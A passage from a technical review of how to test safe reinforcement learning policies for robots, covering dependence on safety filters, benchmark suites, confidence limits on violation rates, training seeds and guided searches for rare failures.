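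In the drone study, the reward was equally misleading in some cases. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained drones to fly a figure of eight under a filter and subtracted from the reward a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction. With a penalty weight of 1, the average total reward fell from 214.1 to 31.2 when they removed the filter. With a weight of 10, it stayed at 210.7, although it varied much more between runs. All the policies still violated constraints without the filter, including those that lost no reward, so they still depended on the filter for safety.

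In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) train robots with both a filter and a reward for actions that the filter would accept. They report that a humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter at run time. When Gadipudi and colleagues applied the same idea to their robots, single robots collided in at most 4 per cent of episodes, but groups of three collided in up to 67 per cent. These collisions are weak evidence against the original method, because Gadipudi and colleagues added the reward to SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO and trained single robots.

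A tester can learn more from runs with and without the filter by pairing them so that both start from the same state. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) does this for robot arms. In one set of 200 pairs, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5 to 94.0 per cent. It made 50 unsafe episodes safe but 3 safe ones unsafe, which the percentages alone would not show. In the reference runs for one benchmark, the filter's prediction still ran, but the filter could not act. Such a run can log every correction the filter would have made.

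The log of filter interventions is also useful when the filter is on. When Haroon and colleagues trained a version of their pendulum policy that could choose an action but not how long to hold it, the filter acted on 80.6 per cent of steps. Hamilton and colleagues evaluated each of 880 trained policies with and without the filter, and warn that training with a filter always risks dependence on it.

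### S-3PO after the filter is gone

Sun and colleagues designed their method, S-3PO, to produce policies that remain safe without the filter. The filter replaces unsafe actions during training, and S-3PO charges the policy for the harm that the filter prevented. A function φ measures the danger of a state, and the *imaginary cost* of an action is

> Δφ = φ(next state after the proposed action) − φ(next state after the corrected action).

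For the vehicle, φ could be the stopping distance minus the remaining distance. If the vehicle starts 10 m away at 10 m/s and coasts for 0.1 s, it is then 9 m away and still needs 10 m to stop, so φ is 1 m. With full braking instead, it would be 9.025 m away at 9.5 m/s and need 9.025 m to stop, so φ would be 0. The imaginary cost of coasting is therefore 1 m, even though the vehicle never coasted.

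S-3PO keeps the expected largest imaginary cost in an episode at or below zero. If the filter never corrects the policy, runs with and without it are identical, so a policy with no imaginary cost is also safe without the filter. The proof requires that the filter make no corrections in any episode. A single correction can make the two runs diverge, and the unfiltered run may then enter states that the policy never visited in training.

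The experiments used nine simulated tasks and two random seeds. After each epoch, Sun and colleagues ran the policy for 10,000 steps without the filter. The table compares S-3PO with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an ordinary learning algorithm that was trained under the same filter but without the imaginary cost. Each cell gives the average cost per episode without the filter, followed by the percentage of steps on which the filter acted when it was on. Hazards and pillars have different cost scales.

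| Task | S-3PO | TRPO with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 hazard | 0.000 / 2.9 | 0.000 / 27.1 |
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0.000 / 1.2 | 0.071 / 17.8 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.171 / 3.4 | 0.087 / 34.3 |
| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0.000 / 0.6 | 0.000 / 31.7 |
| Point robot, 4 pillars | 0.011 / 1.2 | 0.120 / 20.4 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.015 / 2.3 | 0.691 / 35.2 |
| Swimming robot, 1 hazard | 0.031 / 3.8 | 0.260 / 12.4 |
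| Four-legged ant, 1 hazard | 0.000 / 0.01 | 0.383 / 2.8 |
| Two-legged walker, 1 hazard | 0.344 / 3.2 | 0.354 / 3.2 |

When tested without the filter, S-3PO had no safety cost on four tasks and very little on three others. With eight hazards, it had twice the cost of TRPO trained under the filter, even though the filter had acted on only a tenth as many of its steps. A low intervention rate therefore can't replace a test without the filter.

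On the ant, S-3PO's training produced safety that the filter had not. TRPO's cost in training was about 0.35 with the filter and 0.36 without it, while S-3PO had no cost either way. On the walker, S-3PO had a cost of 0.27 even with the filter. Without the filter, it did worse than TRPO trained with no safety measures, which had a cost of 0.24, though two seeds are too few to put much weight on that difference.

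Some of S-3PO's improvement may come from doing less of the task. With eight pillars, it earned 22 per cent less reward than TRPO in the tests without the filter, and 17 per cent less on the ant. On the swimming robot, however, it lost no reward and still cut the cost by almost 90 per cent. Sun and colleagues assume no model mismatch, so all these results belong to the nominal test cell.

### What learning under a filter can guarantee

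Another way to handle a policy's dependence on its filter is to keep the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not reduce the final reward. Their theorem requires a *perfect* filter, which keeps the system inside the feasible set and changes only actions that could take the system out of it. Every training episode must start inside the set, the rewards must be bounded, and the dynamics and filter must not change over time. If the learning algorithm comes within ε of the best reward possible under the filter, the policy and filter together are safe and earn a reward within ε of the best safe policy's.

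The safety part of the theorem holds for any sequence of policies, including a frozen random one, so in this setup all the safety comes from the filter and learning adds only reward. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that runs without its filter, and it couldn't, as the example of the vehicle that never brakes shows.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. Training with this filter produced no violations, and the policies earned at least as much reward as CPO and ordinary SAC. Another filter relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or SAC. These counts cover only the driving policy's training. The filters' backup policy was also trained by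 reinforcement learning in the simulator, so a full count would include any violations from that stage.

### Is it fair to start a method from an unsafe policy?

Developers of a method that requires a safe start could object that a test from an unsafe start measures something they never promised. They could make the same objection to a test that removes a filter meant to stay in place. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume that the filter remains in use, and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says that using the same filter in training and deployment is critical to its approach, because the policy learns to work with it.

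If a paper states that its method needs a safe starting policy, a bad result from an unsafe starting policy doesn't refute the paper's claim. The report should list the result as outside the paper's stated scope and leave it out of any ranking. The result counts as a failure only if the paper claimed safety without stating this requirement.

The tests are still worth running because users can leave the stated scope without knowing it. An operator may believe her controller is safe when its cost is slightly over the budget, and she needs to know whether the method will correct the excess, preserve it or make it worse. A filter can also become too slow to use. In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests, the joint filter took 0.3 ms per step for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, which is a third of the time between control decisions.

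Starting with an unsafe policy tests a method fairly only if the starting states are feasible. The tester should also run the unsafe policy frozen, with no further training, for comparison. If the frozen policy has a safety cost of 75, a cost of 75 after training means the method failed to repair it, and a cost of 200 means the method made it worse.

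## Which of these tests do existing benchmarks offer?

Most researchers use a *benchmark suite*, a package of simulated tasks, measures and reference results, instead of building their own simulator. The tests they run therefore depend largely on what the suite lets them change. But a suite may have features that no one has used. For example, it may let researchers change a robot's mass but include reference results for only one mass.

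### safe-control-gym as a model

Among the older suites, safe-control-gym comes closest to what these tests need. Yuan and colleagues built it around a cart-pole and two versions of a quadrotor, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. The user writes each constraint as a function of the state x and the control input u that must stay at or below zero:

> cʲ(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for every constraint j and every step i.

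For example, two constraints require a pole to stay within 0.2 radians of upright: θ − 0.2 ≤ 0 and −θ − 0.2 ≤ 0, where θ is the pole's angle. The simulator evaluates every constraint at every step and returns the results. From the same runs, a tester can calculate the share of unsafe steps, the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step, and the longest sequence of consecutive unsafe steps. A tester can't calculate all three with a suite that records only the total cost per episode.

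The suite can draw the starting state from any distribution the user chooses. It can do the same for the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, and the quadrotor's mass and resistance to rotation. It can add noise, a step or an impulse to the commands or to the measured state, and push the robot with outside forces. A second program can choose those forces, which allows a test against a learned adversary. All these settings go into one configuration file, which another laboratory can use to set up the same test cell.

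The suite also supplies the equations of the nominal model separately from the simulated system, so a tester can deliberately make the two differ. Yuan and colleagues did this with GP-MPC, a controller that plans with a model and corrects the model from data. They overestimated the model's parameters by 150 per cent and measured how much of the time the controller violated constraints on the cart-pole. GP-MPC needed far less data to reduce its violations than PPO with a learned safety filter, and after training the two did about equally well. This tests constraint satisfaction under model mismatch, but only for controllers that use a model. PPO learned directly on the simulated system, so it faced no mismatch. The suite's robustness comparison, with changed pole lengths and noisy commands, does not include a count of constraint violations.

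### Seven suites compared

Three newer suites are much larger. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has more than sixty tasks and can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or surroundings. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs on graphics processors and has eight safety tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes 17 robust training methods and tests policies under 273 combinations of changed conditions.

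The table also includes Safety Gym, its successor Safety-Gymnasium, and Google's Real-World RL suite, which adds practical faults to standard control tasks. The entries for these three mostly follow the comparisons published with the other suites. A dash means the descriptions do not mention the feature.

| Suite | Constraints | Changeable dynamics | Disturbances | Starting states | Separate test set | Starting policy's cost |
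|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Cost budget | – | Adversaries, kind not stated | New layout every episode | No, same distribution as training | – |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Costs for hazards and speeding | – | – | – | – | – |
| Real-World RL suite | On the state | Mass and similar parameters | Observations, actions, rewards, delays | Randomized | – | – |
| safe-control-gym | On state and input, at every step | Mass, length, rotational inertia | Observations, actions, outside forces | Drawn from a chosen distribution | – | Violations plotted against training data |
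| Robust-Gymnasium | Safety costs on nine tasks | Robot's shape and mass, gravity | Observations, rewards, actions, surroundings | Some object positions | Disturbances can be limited to testing | – |
| CRAX | Adjustable cost budget | – | – | Random goals and hazards | – | Cost curves from training |
| RobustRLlib | Cost budget, used on one robot arm | Gravity, friction, body, motors | Observations, actions, rewards, delays, appearance | Objects and goals can be moved | Fixed grid of conditions | – |

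The suites with the most detailed constraints are mostly not the ones with the widest range of disturbances. CRAX measures safety cost on every task but describes no way to change the dynamics. RobustRLlib can change almost everything, but its main results leave out safety cost.

### What the published results measured

Gu and colleagues distinguish disturbances present in both training and testing from those that appear only in testing. They added random noise to the observations or actions of a PPO policy controlling the half-cheetah robot. Reward fell quickly as the noise grew, and it fell most when the policy had trained without noise. They also had a large language model choose false observations for a four-legged robot, which reduced reward more than random noise of the same size.

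Their safety test used a two-legged walker and two constrained methods, CRPO and a variant called PCRPO. It added noise to either the actions or the cost signal the methods learned from. CRPO's performance dropped quickly, while PCRPO held up better and even did better with noise than without. The test recorded safety cost as well as reward, but the noise was present throughout training, so the test shows whether a method can learn under noise, not whether a finished policy stays safe when noise first appears. Noise in the cost signal can only be tested during training, because a finished policy doesn't use that signal to choose actions.

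The largest experiment in RobustRLlib also concerns reward. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust and 6 standard methods under 220 changed conditions, grouped into four levels of severity. They scaled task performance so that, on most tasks, a random policy scores near 0 and a strong reference policy near 100. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level but by only 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups got worse as the changes grew. A method's stated purpose did not reliably predict its strengths. For example, a method designed to resist false observations was also the best against disturbed actions.

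A delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced a one-legged hopping robot's score by about two thirds. When Chen and colleagues combined the delay with outside pushes and changes in friction, mass and motor strength, the strongest methods kept less than half of their nominal score.

Chen and colleagues report safety separately on only two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm opens a drawer and must keep its cost for approaching its joint limits below 20 per episode. The tests set friction, mass, damping and delay beyond the ranges used in training. SPiDR and PPO with domain randomization both opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84 per cent of episodes, while PPO exceeded it in every episode.

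This is clear evidence that high reward under changed conditions doesn't imply safety. It is weaker evidence that domain randomization loses safety under such changes, because the randomized PPO policy had no cost limit in training and may have exceeded the budget on the nominal system too. The comparison also lacks a policy trained with the same randomization and budget but without SPiDR's penalty for disagreement among simulators. Including one would separate the penalty's contribution to the 84 per cent from the budget's. The figure doesn't mean that SPiDR broke its own constraint, because that constraint limits only the average cost.

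In the other task, a humanoid robot counts as safe if it stays upright for 20 seconds while its commands arrive 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The two policies with the highest reward did this in only about a quarter of episodes. Some methods had trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, so for them only the longest delay was new.

CRAX measures safety cost throughout, but only under nominal conditions. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe learning methods with ordinary PPO on 24 combinations of task and difficulty. PPO-Lagrangian kept its average cost within the budget of 25 on 23 combinations, but earned the highest reward of any safe policy on only two. P3O, which raises a cost penalty whenever the policy is over budget, earned the highest reward of any safe policy on eight, but met the budget on only 17.

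Many of these policies have almost no margin. On the easiest version of a task where a robot travels between goals, five of the seven safe methods finished with an average cost between 24.8 and 25.2. CRAX doesn't test these policies under changed dynamics. Its formal constraint requires the expected cost to stay within the budget from *every* starting state, but its results are averages over 128 episodes, which can stay within the budget even if a few starts are unsafe.

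### What researchers have to add

Existing benchmarks most lack tests that measure safety cost under changed conditions. RobustRLlib keeps the cost signal when it applies a disturbance, so a researcher can add a constrained task and record total cost under each test condition. With CRAX, the researcher has to program changes in mass or friction before measuring cost under them.

CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium also share a task that would make a good test of mismatch. A four-legged robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 2.62 m/s. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian separately in each suite, and both times the reward settled near 3,000 and the cost near the budget of 25. They did not test either suite's policies in the other. Doing so would test an error that no change of mass can reproduce, because the two simulators compute contact with the ground differently.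 The researcher would first have to match the formats of the observations and actions.

Testing unseen starting states takes more manual work. Several suites can randomize the starting state, but their descriptions do not mention a set of held-out starts or a way to tell feasible starts from infeasible ones. Chen and colleagues list six kinds of change that a policy may meet, and the robot's own starting state is not among them. The six are changes in dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, timing, and the appearance or layout of the scene.

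For the starting policy, CRAX provides a useful measure of violations during training:

> cumulative violation = average over training of max { 0, cost − d } / d.

Suppose the budget d is 25 and a learner's cost is 50 for the first half of training and 10 for the second. Its cumulative violation is 0.5, because the later low costs don't offset the earlier excess. A value of zero means the cost stayed within the budget at every evaluation.

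Such a zero can have little to do with the safe learning method. On the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks, no method exceeded the budget at any point, and even ordinary PPO finished within it. In a third task, a humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit. Of the four methods whose violations Tomilin and colleagues tracked, only FOCOPS never exceeded the budget. But its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian, so it probably kept to the limit by hardly running. A researcher therefore also needs the first policy's cost and reward, and a frozen-policy control.

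CRAX also includes an experiment that starts from unsafe policies, though it was meant to speed up learning. Tomilin and colleagues trained ordinary PPO on the hardest version of several tasks, then used the resulting policies as starting points for safe learning methods. On a task in which a two-link arm must reach a target without touching hazards, every method except FOCOPS was still over the budget at the end of training. When PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS trained on the same task from scratch, all three met the budget. The unsafe start seems to have made safety harder to learn, but the safe methods also had only half the usual number of training steps, because PPO had used the other half. Giving them the full number would show whether they recover slowly or not at all.

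### A fixed test set or fresh draws?

RobustRLlib uses the same grid of conditions for every method and runs each frozen policy for 20 episodes per condition with the same random seed. A lucky draw of starting states therefore helps all policies equally, and later papers can compare their results directly with the published ones. Some disturbances still adapt to the policy under test. For these, the grid fixes the maximum size and the rule for finding a harmful disturbance, and the rule finds a different disturbance for each policy.

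Developers can tune a policy to a fixed set, even without meaning to. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a policy, each of which violates its constraint in 5 per cent of episodes. She runs each version on the same 100 test episodes and publishes the best result. If the violations occur independently, the best version has a 72 per cent chance of showing two violations or fewer. On 100 new episodes, that version would average five.

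Tuning can also change which method looks best. In CRAX's main comparison on a block-pushing task, FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and P3O. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered a general PPO setting that limits how far each update can change the policy, the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian and P3O rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put both ahead of FOCOPS. A developer who tried this setting only on her own method could have reported a large improvement that came from tuning and not from a better approach to safe learning.

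Developers can also fit the training conditions to a published test grid. On the walking robots, Chen and colleagues randomized gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times its nominal value in training and tested policies at values from 0.6 to 1.4, most of which were outside the training range. A developer who has read the grid can train on the whole range from 0.6 to 1.4. That is sensible if the robot will meet such conditions, but the grid then no longer tests the policy at any gravity outside its training range.

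Fresh draws prevent a developer from choosing a policy because it happens to do well on particular episodes. The tester publishes the ranges, freezes the policy, and only then draws the exact values, such as 0.73 times nominal gravity with 1.18 times nominal motor strength. One laboratory may draw easier conditions than another, though, so their results aren't directly comparable. Running the rival policies on the same new draw solves this, if their developers have released them. Fresh draws also have to come from the right distribution. Safety Gym's new layouts, for example, are no harder than those in training.

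A researcher can use the fixed grid for development and for comparison with earlier papers, but should base the safety claim on a fresh draw that is used only once. As with held-out starts, a researcher who revises the policy after a failure needs another draw. A benchmark's organizers could also keep a hidden set of conditions and run submitted policies on it. They would have to limit the number of submissions or replace the set periodically, because developers learn a little about the hidden conditions from every published score.

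## How many test runs does a safety claim need?

RobustRLlib's fixed grid gives each policy 20 episodes per condition. A policy that breaks its constraint in one episode out of ten, on average, would still complete all 20 without a violation 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), so 20 clean episodes are weak evidence of safety.

Let p be the probability that a run breaks the constraint. If the runs are independent, n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent *upper limit* on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

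> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With no violations, the upper limit is 3 per cent after 100 runs, 0.3 per cent after 1,000 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. After ten runs, the number each policy made on the walking robot in the SPiDR tests, it would be 26 per cent. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate is above the limit, a test of that many runs will finish without a violation less than one time in twenty. It isn't the probability that the policy is safe.

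Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect. They also rearrange it to plan a trial: to show that the rate is below p₀, a tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀) clean runs, which is 299 for a rate of 1 per cent. Very low rates require too many runs to be practical. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need about 300 million clean miles to show, by this formula, that its cars have fewer than one accident per 100 million miles.

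For drug trials, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two further questions about a count of zero: how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers followed for how long. A robot's contact sensor may miss light touches, in which case the limit covers only the contacts the sensor can detect. The limit also applies per run, so if a run lasts one minute, a rate of 1 per cent would mean almost five violations in an eight-hour day.

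### When some runs break the constraint

With k violations in n runs, the upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer violations is 5 per cent. This is the exact binomial limit, also called the Clopper-Pearson limit. The table gives it in per cent.

| Violations | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
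| 5 | 10.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

A report has to give the confidence level, because a lower one makes the same data look better. At 90 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.8 per cent for no violations in 300 trials and 3.1 per cent for five, according to *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026).

The usual margin of error, added to and subtracted from the estimate, is based on the normal distribution and is unreliable when the violation rate is near zero. If a test finds no violations, the margin is zero, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. One violation in 300 runs gives an upper limit of 0.9 per cent, which is lower than the exact limit for 300 runs with no violations. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the exact limit to decide whether a buyer should accept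 a policy whose inner workings the seller keeps secret.

They also draw a new starting state and new noise for every episode, because the formula requires independent runs. If the policy, dynamics and start are fixed and nothing is random, 300 repeats count as one run. A tester also can't count the 1,000 steps of an episode as 1,000 trials, because a robot in danger at one step is likely to be in danger at the next.

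The limit also assumes the tester chose the policy before the test. For this reason, *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (2026) states its certificate for one fixed candidate. A tester who runs ten candidates 300 times each and keeps one that never fails should divide the 5 per cent by ten, which raises the limit from 1.0 to 1.8 per cent.

### Episodes and training seeds

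A *training seed* fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's first weights and the exploration noise. Ten thousand episodes without a violation put an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on one trained policy's violation rate, but they don't show how safe a policy trained with another seed would be. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' backup policies, for example, varied widely in safety between seeds. Uesato and colleagues' five driving agents had crash rates ranging from one episode in 2,700 to one in 200.

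An operator who will use one policy needs to test it over many episodes, but recommending a *method* requires training with many seeds. The formula for clean runs applies to seeds too. If five seeds out of five produce a safe policy, up to 45 per cent of training runs could still produce an unsafe one. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 seeds, all of which must produce safe policies. Few researchers will train 59 policies per task, so most papers should make a more modest claim about their method.

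For average scores, fewer seeds are enough. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method in CRAX with 20 seeds and measured how the 95 per cent confidence interval narrowed as they included more of them. The interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. On two tasks, though, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with all 20 because the first three happened to give similar scores, which the researchers could not have detected from those three alone. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the chance of a wrong conclusion when comparing two methods.

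Suppose five seeds give policies with mean costs of 18, 21, 22, 24 and 45, and the budget is 25. The mean is 26 and the standard deviation is 10.8. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) recommends a confidence interval of 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of seeds, here 26 ± 9.5. With only five seeds, the multiplier should be 2.78, from Student's t-distribution, which gives 26 ± 13.5. The paper notes that the standard deviation and the interval measure different things, and a report can give both. With 500 seeds in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about ±1, but one policy in five would still have a mean cost of 45. With so few seeds, it is best to print all five costs.

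Pooling episodes from several policies hides the differences between them. If ten policies each have 300 clean episodes, the combined 3,000 support a limit of 0.1 per cent only for the average of those ten policies, not for the method that trained them. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem with tasks in place of seeds. It computes a limit for each task from its episodes, counts the tasks that miss a threshold, and uses that count to put an upper limit on the share of new tasks that would miss it. The same approach can be applied to seeds: if 19 policies out of 20 pass their own tests, up to 22 per cent of future training runs could produce a policy that fails, even before allowing for errors in the 20 tests.

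### Choosing the measure

The next table compares four imaginary delivery robots with a cost budget of 25 per episode. The steady robot has a cost of 20 in every episode. The erratic one has a cost of 400 in 5 per cent of episodes and none in the rest. The third always has a cost of 26, and the fourth never leaves its parking space.

| Robot | Mean cost | Mean cost over budget | Episodes over budget (%) | Mean cost of the worst 10% | Deliveries completed (%) |
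|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 90 |
| Erratic | 20 | 0 | 5 | 200 | 95 |
| Slightly over | 26 | 1 | 100 | 26 | 95 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parked robot ranks first on every measure of safety. The steady and erratic robots have the same mean cost, and the robot that is slightly over budget has by far the worst violation rate. The main measure should match the stated constraint. That is the mean cost for an expected-cost budget, and the violation rate for a constraint that must hold in every run. The other measures are useful for showing what the main one misses.

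The average of the worst 10 per cent of runs is a conditional value at risk. On one level of a simple navigation task, Eckel and colleagues measured a mean cost of 4.94 for CPO, just under the limit of 5, but the worst half of its episodes averaged 6.35. A tail average needs a large sample, because the worst 5 per cent of 300 runs is only 15.

A mean cost is also harder to pin down than a violation rate. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of possible values. For cost, it gives

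> true mean ≤ measured mean + range × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

with confidence 1 − δ. If an episode can cost anything from 0 to 1,000, 300 runs leave an allowance of 71, so a measured mean of 20 can't establish a budget of 25. That would take about 60,000 runs. An interval based on the measured standard deviation is much narrower, but it can miss rare expensive episodes. If one episode in a hundred costs 1,000, it adds 10 to the mean, and 300 runs contain no such episode about 5 per cent of the time.

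GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy doesn't complete the task or goes over the budget. A policy then can't pass by keeping the robot parked or by ending its episodes early. But a robot that gives up and a robot that hits someone get the same score, so the results table also needs a separate column for each kind of failure.

### The longest unsafe stretch

Eckel and colleagues' own measure, from the first section, is EMCC (expected maximum consecutive cost steps). It uses the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode, divided by the episode's length. Dividing by length stops a learner from looking safe because it falls over early. They take the highest share from each batch of training episodes, then average the worst 10 per cent of these values separately for each third of training.

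However, EMCC describes training, and it can be low for a policy that is clearly unsafe. On three levels of the navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of five methods in the last third of training, at about 0.2. Yet its final policies had a cost of at least 9, above the limit of 5, because they took a short cut through the forbidden area. EMCC stayed low because nine consecutive unsafe steps out of 50 are a share of only 0.18. Eckel and colleagues point this out and read EMCC together with the cost curve.

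The batch size also affects the score. The on-policy methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the off-policy methods collected one. Suppose the longest unsafe stretch is half the episode in one episode out of a hundred, and a tenth in the others. Identical behaviour then gives an EMCC of 0.14 with one episode per batch and 0.48 with ten. The larger batches raise TRPO-Lagrangian's scores, so they can't explain why those scores are low, but the values aren't comparable between the two groups. A tester can avoid both problems by computing the share for every test episode of the finished policy and reporting the mean and the tail.

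### A plan with 60 cells

Suppose the test plan has five versions of the dynamics, four disturbances and three sets of starting states. That makes 60 test cells. At 300 runs per cell, each policy needs 18,000 runs.

If a cell has no violations, its 95 per cent limit is 1.0 per cent. The same rule applies to subgroups in drug trials, such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. But each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so among 60 of them about three could be. For all 60 to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, the tester divides the 5 per cent among the cells:

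> 1 − (0.05/60)^(1/300) = 2.3 per cent.

One violation raises a cell's joint limit to 3.1 per cent. Lowering the joint limit to 1 per cent for cells with no violations would take 706 runs per cell, or 42,360 in all.

A tester can use fewer runs by committing in advance to a single claim, that every cell's failure rate is below 1 per cent, and making it only if all 18,000 runs finish without a failure. If any cell had a failure rate of 1 per cent or more, that cell alone would produce a failure at least 95 per cent of the time, so the claim needs no correction for the number of cells. But a single failure rules out the claim, and a policy that fails on average once in 10,000 runs in every cell would complete all 18,000 without a failure only about one time in six.

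The 18,000 clean runs also limit the *average* rate over the cells to 0.017 per cent. A single cell could still have a rate of 1 per cent, and the average describes real use only if all 60 conditions are equally common there.

The worst cell's observed violation rate, by contrast, can overstate its true rate. If every cell has a true rate of 1 per cent, the worst of the 60 will typically show seven or eight violations in 300 runs, or about 2.5 per cent, by chance alone. The tester should report the worst cell's result, then run that cell again with fresh draws to estimate its true rate.

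This plan takes little computing time in simulation. With 1,000 steps per run, 18,000 runs take 18 million steps, less than 4 per cent of the 500 million that Tomilin and colleagues used to train each policy. CRAX simulates a humanoid at up to 340,000 steps a second, so the test could take about a minute. On a real robot, 18,000 one-minute runs would take 300 hours, so it makes more sense to run only the nominal cell and the few cells that were worst in simulation.

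### Searching for rare failures

Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. With a typical trained policy, it fell once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fall, random testing needed more episodes than the roughly 300,000 used in training. They instead trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, using data from earlier versions of the policy, which failed more often. To find a failure, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell.

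| Median episodes needed to find one failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

They also tried replaying the starts that had caused failures in training. This was often quicker than random testing, but one humanoid policy had learned to handle all of those starts and still fell from others. The guided search has a similar weakness, because it relies on the finished policy failing in ways related to how its earlier versions failed.

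More recent suites, such as Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib, can also search for harmful disturbances. A bad score from such a search proves that the policy has a weakness, but it doesn't measure how often the policy will fail in use.

To get a rate, the tester has to correct for the choice of starts. Each run gets a weight, equal to the probability of its start in use divided by its probability in the test:

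> estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ weight × failure,

where "failure" is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1 per cent of starts in use are hard, but the tester makes half of 1,000 runs from hard starts. Ten of those runs fail and no others do. The raw rate is 1 per cent, but each hard run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 0.02 per cent. Random testing would need about 5,000 runs to find one such failure.

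Uesato and colleagues sampled starting states in proportion to their normal probability times the square root of the risk predicted by a network. To estimate the true failure rate within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving. If the network gives some dangerous starts too low a risk, the test will seldom include them and the estimate will usually be too low. They therefore suggest also running random tests, and using the random tests' results if they contain several failures.

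If a search finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives a limit only for the mix of starts that the search chose. As with the mean cost in the section on starting states, the tester can convert this to a limit for normal use by multiplying it by the largest weight, provided that the search could have drawn every start. In the example, ordinary starts have the largest weight, 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so 1,000 runs without a failure would give a limit of about 0.6 per cent, about twice the limit from 1,000 random runs without a failure.

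### What a results table must contain

The table's heading should state the constraint, the length of a run, the confidence level, and whether the limits hold for each cell separately or jointly. The invented example below shows three of the 60 cells for one warehouse robot policy, with 300 runs per cell. The robot must not touch a shelf at any step of a run, and the 95 per cent limits hold jointly.

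| Test cell | Runs with contact | Upper limit (%) | Smallest clearance | Deliveries completed (%) | Runs with contact, frozen starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal floor, no push, training starts | 0 | 2.3 | 9 cm | 98 | 0 |
| Slippery floor, no push, held-out starts | 1 | 3.1 | 0 cm | 95 | 0 |
| Slippery floor and load, sideways push, starts near shelves | 4 | 4.9 | 0 cm | 91 | 12 |

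If the constraint is a cost budget, the table also needs the mean cost with its upper limit and the average cost of the worst runs. Infeasible starts go in separate rows, and a policy with a safety filter needs a column for how often the filter intervened.

For a claim about a method, a second table has one row per training seed, including the seeds that failed to learn. Each row gives the number of runs that broke the constraint, the worst cell and the share of tasks completed. Failures from a guided search go in a separate list, with the starting state and disturbance for each, so that other researchers can replay them. The report should also include the number of runs the search took to find them.
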